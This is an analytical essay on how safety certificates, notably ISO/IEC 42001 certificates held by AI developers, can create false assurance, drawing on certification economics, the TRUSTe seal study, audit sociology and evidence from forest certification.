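# When safety certification creates false assurance about AI systems

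## What a safety certificate says about an AI system

A safety certificate is a formal statement that a product, organisation or process meets a stated standard. An independent body, the certifier, issues it after a check, for people who cannot make that check themselves. Certificates are familiar from food, factories and aircraft, and AI developers now hold them too. A certificate justifies only as much trust as the check behind it does. People who rely on it for more than that have false assurance.

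In January 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had received a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI (Anthropic, 2025). It called the certificate independent validation of its framework for handling risk, which it said includes testing and monitoring "to verify systems behave as intended". OpenAI also displays an ISO 42001 badge on its *Security & privacy* page, where it describes a management system covering its consumer and business products and models.

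The certificate concerns how the company runs its AI work. It doesn't show that an outsider tested the model or found that it behaves as intended, or that the certificate depended on such a finding. A hospital purchasing manager looking for a model to summarise patients' records could easily conclude all of this from reading one of these pages.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ISO (2023) classes it as a management system standard, so a company meets it by putting policies and procedures in place, following them, checking the results and correcting what went wrong. ISO says the standard works across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

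The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), which adopts the international standard unchanged, sets out the requirements in full. A company must have a written AI policy and named people responsible for it. It must assess the risks its systems pose to itself, to individuals and to societies, decide how to treat those risks, carry out the treatment and check that it works. It must also audit itself at planned intervals, report the results to top management and correct any failure to meet the requirements. A developer that had never considered whether its product could hurt anyone would not meet this standard.

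However, the standard leaves the most important decisions to the company. The company decides what the management system covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its own management approves any risk that remains after treatment. An annex lists reference controls, which are measures that change a risk, but the company may leave controls out if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability. The control on testing calls for the company to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to set criteria for using those methods. It doesn't specify which tests to use or what score a system must reach.

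The hospital could therefore see the same certificate from two developers, one that tolerates a serious error in one summary out of a thousand and another that tolerates one in fifty. Each would need to have justified its limit, measured its system against it and followed its own procedures.

According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger one, so a buyer has to find out whether the certificate covers the product on offer. Some companies make this easy. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), for instance, has a grid showing which of its enterprise products fall under which security and privacy frameworks. The FAQ also says that a new firm may be able to obtain a certificate before its business is fully operating, if it can show that the right procedures exist.

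Well-run companies probably build safer models, but the size of the effect is unknown. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment that covers both how a team built a system and how the system performs, because they regard each as an incomplete signal of quality. They treat it as widely accepted that good process shapes a system's behaviour, and add that testing cause and effect rigorously would need long-running studies across many fields. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a similar caution in a note to its definition of a control, which says that controls may not always have the intended effect.

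### The certification chain

Several organisations stand between the standard and the hospital, and each vouches for something different.

ISO writes standards but does not check whether anyone meets them. As ISO explains on its page about certification, it issues no certificates, so no company can truthfully claim that ISO certified it.

An accreditation body, in turn, checks the certifiers. In the United States this is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and in Britain it is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). When UKAS accredited the standards company BSI, its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, it explained that accreditation confirms a certifier's competence, impartiality and consistency. The international organisation for accreditation bodies is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which has replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Accreditation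 is voluntary, so a certifier can issue certificates without it, and ISO points out that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable.

The certifier decides whether to grant the certificate. Anthropic's certifier, Schellman Compliance, started certifying AI companies before ISO had published AI-specific requirements for certifiers. Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September 2024 that it was the first certifier with ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic announced its certificate less than four months later. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, adding AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* programme now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the documents that apply. The timing is not evidence that Schellman did poor work.

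The auditor, either an employee of the certifier or a separate firm, gathers and judges the evidence. Full certification to ISO/IEC 42001 involves two audit stages. The AIQI Consortium gives no standard number of days for them because the time depends on factors such as the size, complexity and maturity of the management system.

The company being audited, here Anthropic, defines the scope, supplies the records, and picks its certifier. ISO advises companies to evaluate several certifiers before choosing one.

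Regulators, the public and buyers such as the hospital rely on the result but see the least of the audit. Anthropic helped by putting the issued certificate on its website, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, contains little more than the name of the standard, a one-sentence description of it and a date. A purchasing manager who wants to know what the standard requires can buy a copy from ISO for 225 Swiss francs. The auditor may have spent days with the company's records, but almost nothing the auditor learned reaches the hospital.

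### Testing, audit, certification and accreditation

People often use these four words loosely, and the differences matter for judging a certificate.

Testing means running the system and measuring what it does, such as giving a model a thousand patient records and counting the summaries that leave out an allergy. An audit is broader. The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines it as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively to establish how far the audited party meets the criteria. The evidence may include test results or consist entirely of documents. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of people who check AI systems for a living, separates a technical audit, which examines a system's inputs and outputs, from a compliance audit, which examines whether a team completed the required steps.

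Certification is the formal statement that may follow an audit. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) defines it, using the international vocabulary, as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Accreditation is approval of the certifier. Companies often confuse the two terms. Salesforce announced "ISO 42001 accreditation" for its Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI products, and OpenAI lists its certificates under the heading "Our accreditations". Taken literally, those words would mean that another body had approved Salesforce and OpenAI to certify others.

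"Third party" also has more than one meaning. In certification, an outside firm that the auditee hires counts as a third party. Groves and colleagues reserve the term for reviewers with no contract with the auditee and call a hired outsider a second party, though they admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Kim and colleagues apply the term to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. So when a company announces that an independent third party has checked its AI, a reader still needs to find out who hired that party.

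Certificates also differ in what they are about:

- A product certificate states that the product itself meets set requirements. This is what the hospital would like to have for its model.
- A management-system certificate states that an organisation runs its affairs in a set way. ISO/IEC 42001 belongs here, as do the well-known standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001).
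- A personal certificate states that an individual has the skills for a job, such as auditing AI systems.

Certifiers know that readers confuse management-system certification with product certification, and they write rules to prevent it. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, tells clients with management-system certificates that the mark covers "your management system, not your products". NQA, another certifier, forbids clients to put its marks on products or packaging, or to use them in any way that could be read as a claim about the product. Yet Red Hat announced that "Red Hat OpenShift AI has successfully achieved ISO 42001 certification", and OpenShift AI is a product. The company may only have meant that its management system covers OpenShift AI, but a buyer could not tell that from the sentence.

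### Three ways to arrive at false assurance

The hospital might buy the model, trust the certificate and see patients come to harm. This could happen in three quite different ways.

A safety standard can omit a danger. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarize patient records, and the model is certified under a standard that limits factual errors in summaries but has no requirement about missing information. The auditor makes no mistakes and the model meets every requirement, but it drops allergies from long records. The certificate is then a false pass, in the sense that the product is unsafe although it meets the standard.

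In another case, the standard limits omissions, but the auditor misses the danger by testing only short records or accepting figures that the developer has tidied up. This is also a false pass, but a simpler kind, because the product received the certificate without meeting the standard.

A certificate can also create false assurance when it was correctly awarded. The standard may be sensible, the auditor careful and every word on the certificate true, but a hospital can still take it to mean more than it does. For example, a manager might treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a test result for a model.

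The three problems should be kept distinct because their remedies have little in common. A stricter standard doesn't help if the auditor sees only what the auditee chooses to show, and readers can still misunderstand what an audit covered however thorough it was. The problems can also occur together, in which case fixing one may leave most of the harm in place.

The most obvious risk with ISO/IEC 42001 is that people will misread it. ISO presents the standard as a guide to management, so the absence of a safety threshold is hardly a defect. It becomes a problem when somebody, whether an inexperienced buyer or an expert, uses the certificate to settle whether a model is safe. Even UKAS, whose business is accreditation, described the standard as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles". Such a framework may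 make safe systems more likely, but it cannot ensure that systems are safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related mistake called an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial or simplified object of study as enough to judge the whole. Its example is an evaluator who examines one component in isolation and draws conclusions about the risk from the entire company. The hospital's manager reasons in the opposite direction, from the company's procedures to the behaviour of one model.

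Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. A management-system certificate can remain accurate through several model releases because it describes a company's procedures rather than its models, and procedures change more slowly. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a new risk assessment when the company makes significant changes.

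### Why outside checks are worth having

Brundage and colleagues argue that neither full disclosure by developers nor government inspection would be enough to replace certificates. Much of what an outsider needs to know about an advanced model is confidential, often for good reasons. Publishing the details of a security system, for example, helps people break it. What a company could safely publish would still take expert judgement to interpret. Companies that check themselves have a poor record in other industries, and in AI an outsider often cannot tell whether a developer has softened or withheld bad results. Governments may lack the technical expertise and capacity, and may move too slowly.

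An old proposal is to have independent experts examine a developer's confidential material under strict rules and publish a conclusion that others can use, much as financial auditors do with company accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also state how much confidence each conclusion deserves, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels. There is also an economic argument for sharing one good investigation among a thousand hospitals, since they cannot each investigate a developer and the developer would not let them in.

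The part of the argument about governments is the weakest, since a government that wanted more inspectors could hire them. The part about access is harder to answer, because someone from outside has to see what the public cannot, whether that person works for a certifier or the state. The limited evidence on public opinion also supports outside checks. BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes focus groups in which 35 members of the public stressed the importance of independent assessment and distrusted checks carried out only by profit-seeking developers.

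A certificate is only as good as the standards, assessment methods and certifiers behind it. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, draws on conversations with certification experts in fields from nuclear safety to medical devices. It reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because standards and assessment methods have to develop first. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval at the time, and the centre doubted that voluntary AI certificates were ready to establish trust. The standard and accredited certifiers now exist, but the trade association techUK, summarising a later government roadmap, reports that the quality of what AI assurance companies sell is still unclear and that ways of checking those companies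 are still developing.

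## How much a certificate should change your mind

Suppose the hospital's purchasing manager believes that 70% of the record-summarising models on the market are safe, and then learns that one of them has a certificate. How much more the manager should trust that model depends on three numbers:

- p, the share of all systems that are safe
- s, the share of safe systems that pass the certifier's check
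- f, the share of unsafe systems that pass it

If every system goes through the check, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a certified system is safe:

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The chance that a certified system is safe is the number of safe systems that pass divided by the number of all systems that pass. Suppose 70% of systems are safe (p = 0.70) and 95% of safe systems pass (s = 0.95). Out of 1,000 systems, a lax certifier that passes 90% of unsafe systems (f = 0.90) certifies 665 safe systems and 270 unsafe ones. A certified system then has about a 71% chance of being safe, up from 70% before certification, so the manager has learned almost nothing. A strict certifier that passes 10% of unsafe systems (f = 0.10) certifies the same 665 safe systems but only 30 unsafe ones, which raises the chance to about 96%.

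The result depends almost entirely on f. If the lax certifier passed every good product, so that s rose to 1, the chance would increase by only one percentage point, to 72%. f includes every unsafe system that gets a certificate, whether the standard omitted the danger or the auditor missed it.

### When a certificate does harm

A weak certificate does little harm to a manager who correctly weighs it as one more piece of evidence. The harm comes when buyers rely on the certificate instead of making their own checks.

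Of the 1,000 systems, 300 are unsafe. Suppose that before certificates existed, hospitals tested each system on their own records and caught half of the unsafe ones, so 150 got through. Once certificates exist, hospitals stop testing and buy any system that has one. The lax certifier lets 270 unsafe systems through, and the strict certifier lets 30 through.

Let m be the share of unsafe systems that buyers' own checks would have missed, which is 0.50 in this example. Without certificates, 300 × m unsafe systems get through, compared with 300 × f if buyers rely on certificates alone. Harm therefore increases whenever f is greater than m, however many unsafe systems there are. But a certificate carries some information whenever f is below s, which is 0.95. A certifier with an f of 0.60 or 0.80 therefore gives hospitals some information but still leaves them worse off if they rely on it alone.

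This can happen even if hospitals keep testing certified models, but a little less carefully. Assuming their mistakes are unrelated to the certifier's, more unsafe systems get through with the lax certifier than before once the hospitals' tests catch fewer than about 44% of the unsafe systems they check, down from 50%. With the strict certifier, fewer than 150 would get through even if hospitals stopped testing altogether.

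The example makes several assumptions:

- Buyers had working checks to lose. A small clinic that never tested anything has an m of 1, so no certificate can make it worse off in this way. The same certificate could help the clinic and harm a large hospital.
- Every unsafe system reaches as many patients as any other and does as much damage.
- Buyers purchase no more AI than they did before. If certificates persuade hesitant hospitals to adopt these models, more patients are exposed.
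- Every developer applies for a certificate.
- Certification leaves p unchanged, so it sorts systems without making any of them safer.

### Improvement and selection

Certifiers would dispute the last assumption, since they often present better practice as the main benefit of certification. If preparing for an audit leads developers to fix faults, p goes up.

Suppose developers fix 20% of the unsafe systems before the audit. That leaves 240, and the lax certifier passes 216 of them. The share of safe systems has risen from 70% to 76%, and a certified system now has a 77% chance of being safe. But 216 is well above the 150 unsafe systems that got through when hospitals did their own testing. If g is the share of unsafe systems that developers fix, harm falls only when (1 − g)f is less than m. For the lax certifier, developers would have to fix more than four-ninths of the unsafe systems, or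 at least 134 out of 300. Certification could also increase the number of unsafe systems, for instance if a developer moved engineers from testing to paperwork.

Theory gives some reason to expect certification to improve quality. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models a market in which sellers choose the quality of their products. A certifier gives buyers better information, which makes quality more profitable, so sellers provide more of it, though still less than they would if buyers had full information. A lax certifier gives buyers little information, so it creates little of this incentive.

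Certification can improve systems or just select those that were already safe, and the two are easy to confuse. The strict certifier in the original example improved nothing, yet 96% of the systems it certified were safe, compared with 11% of those it refused (35 out of 305). Someone comparing the two groups might wrongly conclude that certification had made systems much safer. They could also miss a real improvement. If a certifier made every developer fix a serious fault and then passed them all, there would be no uncertified group to compare. Separating selection from improvement is the main difficulty in measuring what forest and fishery labels achieve. Good selection is enough for a hospital choosing between models, but a government that wants the whole industry to become safer needs improvement.

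### Adverse selection and the TRUSTe seal

Unsafe developers may be keener than safe ones to apply for a voluntary certificate, because a dubious company has more to gain from the certifier's reputation than a famous company that already has its own. Economists call this adverse selection.

A certificate can be evidence that a system is unsafe if developers of unsafe systems are more likely to apply for one. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 systems are safe, and developers submit 10% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones to a lax certifier. If it passes 95% of the safe systems it receives and 90% of the unsafe ones, it certifies 665 safe systems and 540 unsafe ones. A certified system then has a 55% chance of being safe, compared with 70% for a system picked at random from the 10,000.

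In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) found this pattern among websites. TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals, which sites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. To test whether the seals indicated good behavior, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a fresh email address in every web form it found and counted the messages it received. It also installed sites' programs on virtual computers to scan for spyware, and checked sites for scams and excessive pop-ups. Edelman matched these ratings for about half a million of the most visited sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine.

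| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. Most sites with the seal were trustworthy, but a user who saw it should have been slightly more cautious. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site. It shrank but stayed statistically significant when he looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

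BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-reports. Edelman takes the comparison as a sign that stricter entry requirements work. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With only three bad sites in the BBBOnLine group, none of the regressions shows a statistically significant advantage for BBBOnLine, and the estimate for more complex sites is unfavourable to it. Strictness also had drawbacks, as BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

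TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. It also said that one of four sites Edelman had singled out was on its list by mistake and had never held a seal.

The objection about privacy has some merit. TRUSTe's standard concerned disclosure and choice over personal data, and Edelman accepts that a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking it, so the 50 bad sites may well have met the standard. Edelman answers that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. If so, they were misled whether or not the sites met the standard.

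The 12% refusal rate is much weaker evidence, because it is compatible with almost any f. TRUSTe could have reached 12% by refusing exactly the untrustworthy applicants, which would make f zero, or by refusing applicants by lottery, in which case the seal would have carried no information. The claim that every site had to change something is about improvement, and it could be true alongside Edelman's result, because the sites that applied may have been even worse beforehand.

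If users had learned that the seal meant little, they would have ignored it, and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that sites kept paying because some users learn slowly or never do. A group of reputable companies founded TRUSTe, and their reputation may have carried over to later members. Archived membership lists are consistent with this explanation. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. But the ratings describe how sites behaved at the end of the period, so this trend is less certain than the main result.

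The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2015), alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe's chief executive expressed regret, but called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out reviews in most cases. Sites it had not reviewed kept the seal for another year without a new check.

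The TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification launched in March 2024, according to MediaNews4U. Successful applicants receive a seal, a letter of attestation and an annual review, according to TrustArc's *Responsible AI* page. Edelman's data are twenty years old and concern websites, so they are not evidence that the AI certificate is bad. To judge it, a buyer would need to know who applies and how often unsafe applicants pass.

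### Certifiers who gain by revealing little

A certifier may know a great deal about a product and still publish only "pass". In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) models markets where sellers know how good their products are, buyers don't, and a monopoly certifier can find out and choose how much to disclose. In a range of these markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

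In a small example, three sellers have products worth $10, $50 and $90 to buyers, who can't tell the products apart and assume that anything uncertified is worth $10. The certifier charges every seller the same fee.

If the certifier publishes exact values, the $10 seller gains nothing from a certificate and won't buy one. The $50 seller will pay up to $40. The certifier can collect at most $80, by charging two sellers $40 each. If it instead sets a standard that all three products meet and publishes only "certified", buyers will pay the average value, $50, for any certified product. Each seller then gets $40 more than without a certificate and is willing to pay that much for one, so the certifier collects $120. It earns more by telling buyers nothing, because sellers pay to avoid the suspicion that falls on anyone without a certificate.

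The result depends on how the certifier charges. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier whose fee varies with the grade can make the same profit while disclosing everything. In the example, it would charge nothing for the $10 grade, $40 for the $50 grade and $80 for the $90 grade, again a total of $120. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators wanted credit rating agencies to charge flat fees, so that no agency would earn more by giving a better grade. The paper's model leaves out that temptation by assuming that the certifier follows the disclosure rule it has announced. A flat fee may therefore reduce grade inflation but also give certifiers a reason to publish less.

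The model has a more serious limitation for safety certificates. Pollrich and Strausz assume that every product is worth selling to somebody, so vagueness changes who gets the money but wastes nothing. A model that drops allergies from patients' records may be worth less than nothing to a hospital, and then vagueness leads to deaths as well as lost money. Lizzeri's model also takes quality as fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier has to reveal information to give sellers a reason to invest in quality. It also finds that some vagueness can be useful where sellers might bribe the certifier.

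If Lizzeri is right, we should expect certifiers with little competition to set low thresholds and keep the details to themselves. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, describes cases that fit this prediction. Certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically treat exact test results as confidential. The voluntary American Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the figures. Certifiers may also have an innocent reason to withhold exact scores, since middling sellers might avoid a voluntary scheme that published them.

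It would count against Lizzeri's theory if monopoly certifiers charging flat fees regularly published detailed, unflattering results voluntarily. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, so it would also count against his theory if certifiers became vaguer as rivals entered the market. That could easily happen where sellers choose their certifier and prefer a lenient one.

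### Audit as ritual

Lizzeri's certifier knows the truth and withholds it. Sociologists have described another possibility, in which nobody learns the truth and nobody intends to deceive.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society expects a responsible organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy and money whether or not they work. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects a company from a charge of negligence even if no one enforces it. The expected procedures are often a poor fit for the practical work, and following them exactly would cause trouble. Organisations therefore keep the official structure in place for outsiders to see, while staff do the work informally. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling.

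Close inspection would expose the gap between an organisation's formal policies and its practice, so organisations keep inspection light and ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan include accrediting agencies among the outsiders who accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable than trying to inspect and control it. An AI developer could fit this description even if all its employees were honest. It might have a risk register, a responsible officer and a release policy, all in good order for the auditor, while its engineers decide when to release a model without consulting any of them.

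Meyer and Rowan argue that the shared show of confidence also commits people to making things work behind the scenes, and they take no position on whether the overall effect is good or bad. They expect less decoupling where customers can easily judge the product, because efficiency tends to decide who succeeds there. Their theory should therefore apply most strongly to products whose failures are hard to see, such as a missing line in a patient's summary.

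Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, applied similar ideas to auditing. In the 1990s he argued that Britain had gone through an "audit explosion", as the methods of financial audit spread to hospitals, universities and many other organisations. Auditors could rarely judge the work directly, so they checked the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing whatever records an audit needed. Audits reassured outsiders, and when something went wrong, people usually called for more auditing. A management-system certificate is close to what Power described, since the auditor examines how a developer checks its models.

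Power's terms are used more widely than the evidence justifies. Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* acknowledges the extraordinary success of Power's 1994 paper but disputes its diagnosis. Power's own *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022) gives a self-critical account of how the thesis came about. The argument is also hard to test if every audit, good or bad, can count as a ritual.

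If certification is mostly ritual, developers with excellent paperwork should do no better than others in unannounced tests of their models, and a bad audit finding should lead to new documents more often than to a delayed release. Meyer and Rowan also predict that organisations that base their claim to support on real evaluation will be less likely to survive than those that simply conform. The ritual account would be hard to defend if audit results reliably predicted failures, or if developers regularly held back products because of what an auditor found.

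The certifier's own files would help show which account fits a particular scheme. If they contain detailed test results that the public never sees, as at Underwriters Laboratory, requiring publication could immediately reduce what buyers lose from f, because buyers could set their own threshold. If the files contain only records of procedures, publishing them would tell buyers little, and somebody would first have to test the product. The effect of changing who pays the auditors would also help tell the accounts apart. If auditors miss things because everyone prefers not to look, this change should make little difference, but in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, it was part of a package of changes that made their reports more accurate.

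## What the standard measures: forest and fishery labels

Forest and fishery labels are useful for studying certification because outsiders can measure its results without the certifier's help. Satellites record where tree cover disappears, camera traps record which animals remain, and government scientists estimate how many fish are left. The best-known labels belong to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, and the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), founded in 1997.

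An outcome standard limits harm directly, for instance by capping the area of forest a company may clear. A process standard requires steps that ought to reduce harm, such as writing a management plan or training loggers. Companies can follow a process standard while the outcome stays the same or gets worse. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) cites earlier research from northern Honduras, where loggers on FSC-certified plots used more environmentally friendly practices than loggers on conventional plots, yet fewer trees grew back on them.

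Sometimes the required steps don't work. But the outcome can also fail to improve because the company was already taking those steps, because there was little harm to prevent, or because most of the harm comes from people the company doesn't control.

### How FSC certification works

FSC grew out of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments failed to agree on a convention to stem tropical deforestation. Its ten principles cover issues such as legal compliance, workers' rights, Indigenous peoples' rights, relations with local communities, management planning, monitoring and the care of forests with high conservation value. Deforestation was an important reason for founding FSC, but it is one of many issues the standard covers.

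FSC writes the rules and independent certifiers apply them. A certificate lasts five years, with an inspection every year. Auditors who find a shortfall issue a corrective action request, which sets out what the forest manager must change to get or keep the certificate.

These requests give a rough idea of what certification changes. An analysis of more than 1,000 requests to 35 Mexican forests found that most dealt with minor procedural issues, and that the requests focused more on social, economic and legal matters than on the state of the forest. But Newsom and Hewitt examined requests to 129 certified operations in 21 countries and found that most required substantive changes on the ground. Blackman and colleagues, who cite both studies, describe the literature as thin and mixed.

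### Deforestation in Mexico

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter tested whether FSC certification reduced deforestation in Mexico and could not detect an effect (*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, 2018). Their 2015 working paper, which describes the method in detail, covers 3,010 forest management units, 64 of which were certified at some point. Satellite images showed what share of each unit lost its trees each year from 2001 to 2012.

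Certified units were on average about six times as large as uncertified ones, and 94% of them were communally owned, compared with 39% of the rest. Simply comparing the two groups would have mixed the effect of certification with the effects of these differences. Blackman and colleagues therefore looked at how clearing in each unit changed when it became certified, after allowing for changes that affected all units in the same year. They also matched each certified unit with uncertified ones in the same region that had a similar predicted chance of seeking certification. As a further test, they compared only units that held a certificate at some time.

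They looked for improvement in the two years before certification, when managers might be preparing for the audit, and in the years after it. They also ran separate tests by region and for units that log selectively, felling only trees that meet set criteria for age and size. No version of the main analysis showed a statistically significant effect.

This is good evidence against a large reduction, but it doesn't show that the effect was zero. In the matched sample, units lost about 0.11% of their area a year. The estimated effect of certification was an increase of 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly a quarter less clearing to about 80% more, so a one-fifth reduction in deforestation could easily have gone undetected.

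There was also little deforestation to prevent. The average unit covered 3,645 hectares and lost less than four hectares a year. Early promoters of certification in Mexico had sought out already well-managed forests and avoided those where deforestation and illegal logging were common. The uncertified units in the study also had government logging permits, which require a management plan. So the study compares FSC forests with other legally managed forests, and provides little evidence of how certification would affect an unmanaged forest.

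### A ban on clearing in Chile

Deforestation in Chile was mostly a business decision by timber companies, which were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) found that between 1986 and 2011, owners converted 38% of the natural forest on the properties studied.

In the early 2000s, three private schemes tried to stop the conversion of natural forest to plantations in Chile. They were FSC; CERTFOR, a national certificate that the forestry industry had helped to create; and the Joint Solutions Project, an agreement between large timber companies and environmental groups that followed a public campaign against Chilean wood. All three explicitly prohibited conversion and called for outside monitoring, so Heilmayr and Lambin could compare schemes that had almost the same commitments.

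Heilmayr and Lambin matched similar properties and compared how their conversion rates changed between 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. The average rate across all the properties was 2.35% a year in the earlier period. FSC alone reduced the annual rate by about 0.87 percentage points, give or take 0.37, and the Joint Solutions Project alone reduced it by about 0.51 points. CERTFOR alone had no statistically significant effect. They also found no sign that clearing had moved to neighbouring properties.

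FSC properties had tended to clear less forest even before certification, but the study compares changes over time, so that earlier difference can't by itself account for the result. The wording of the ban can't explain much of the gap between FSC and CERTFOR either. One difference is that FSC also restricted certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest in the past, so companies could not clear first and apply later. Heilmayr and Lambin emphasise cooperation between companies and environmental groups. Nearly all the companies that FSC certified in its first five years in Chile had helped these groups write its national rules, while CERTFOR excluded the groups. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove cooperation caused the better result.

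The results still fell far short of the standards, which all called for conversion to stop. Together, the schemes cut conversion by between 2% and 23%. They saved about 3,800 hectares, while owners on the studied properties converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years. Part of the shortfall arises because the study's later period includes years before the schemes took effect. But where companies continued to clear forest after certification, the certification was a simple false pass, because they kept their certificates despite doing what the standard prohibited. The ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, has reported that the firms certifying forest products remain largely unregulated despite their influence on what companies tell consumers and investors.

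### Farmers, loggers and the Brazilian Amazon

Loggers in the Amazon usually take a few valuable trees and leave the rest standing. The greater danger is that farmers later use the loggers' access routes to reach the forest and clear it illegally. So a certified company may follow every felling rule and still lose its forest.

In *Inviting oversight*, Rana and Sills (2024) studied this problem in the states of Pará and Rondônia, using data from 2001 to 2019. They divided satellite images into small squares and matched squares in certified forests with similar squares in forests that were also set aside for sustainable logging but were not certified, or not yet certified. They found strong selection, meaning that certified forests differed systematically from the others. After controlling for this, they found that certification still reduced the probability of deforestation, although the result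 held less well in some regions. They conclude that certificates can help most where government is weak and the pressure to clear land is high.

That is almost the opposite of Mexico, where promoters chose well-run forests with little clearing. If both studies are right, a certifier that wants to reduce deforestation should look for applicants in difficult places. It would have to accept a higher risk of failure, and its certified forests might look worse on average than those of a certifier that picked only the best.

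*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) estimated that FSC certification reduced total deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, and the incidence of air pollution by 31%. But it also found that certification increased perforation, meaning gaps inside otherwise continuous forest, by an average of four square kilometres. An auditor who looked only at total forest area would have missed the perforation.

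There are too few good studies to average these results. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025), a review for the Green Climate Fund's evaluation unit, looked for research in developing countries that could distinguish the effects of these interventions from coincidence. It found only five such studies of certification, one of them on shade-grown coffee in Ethiopia. The Ethiopian and Indonesian studies reported less deforestation, the Mexican study and another from Latin America found no significant reduction, and a study of Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia gave mixed results. The review could not pool the five because they measured outcomes too differently. It did not include the Chilean study or *Inviting oversight*, which would make the overall results slightly more favourable.

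### A satellite study of whole countries

A much broader analysis, *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, April 2026), compared satellite records of tree loss in forested countries from 2013 to 2023 with the area certified in each country under FSC or its main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). The world lost between 21 and 32 million hectares of forest canopy a year, with no significant overall trend. Countries with more certified forest did not lose less canopy.

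This is evidence against any claim that certification has solved deforestation, but for several reasons it is a weak test of whether certificates work in the forests they cover.

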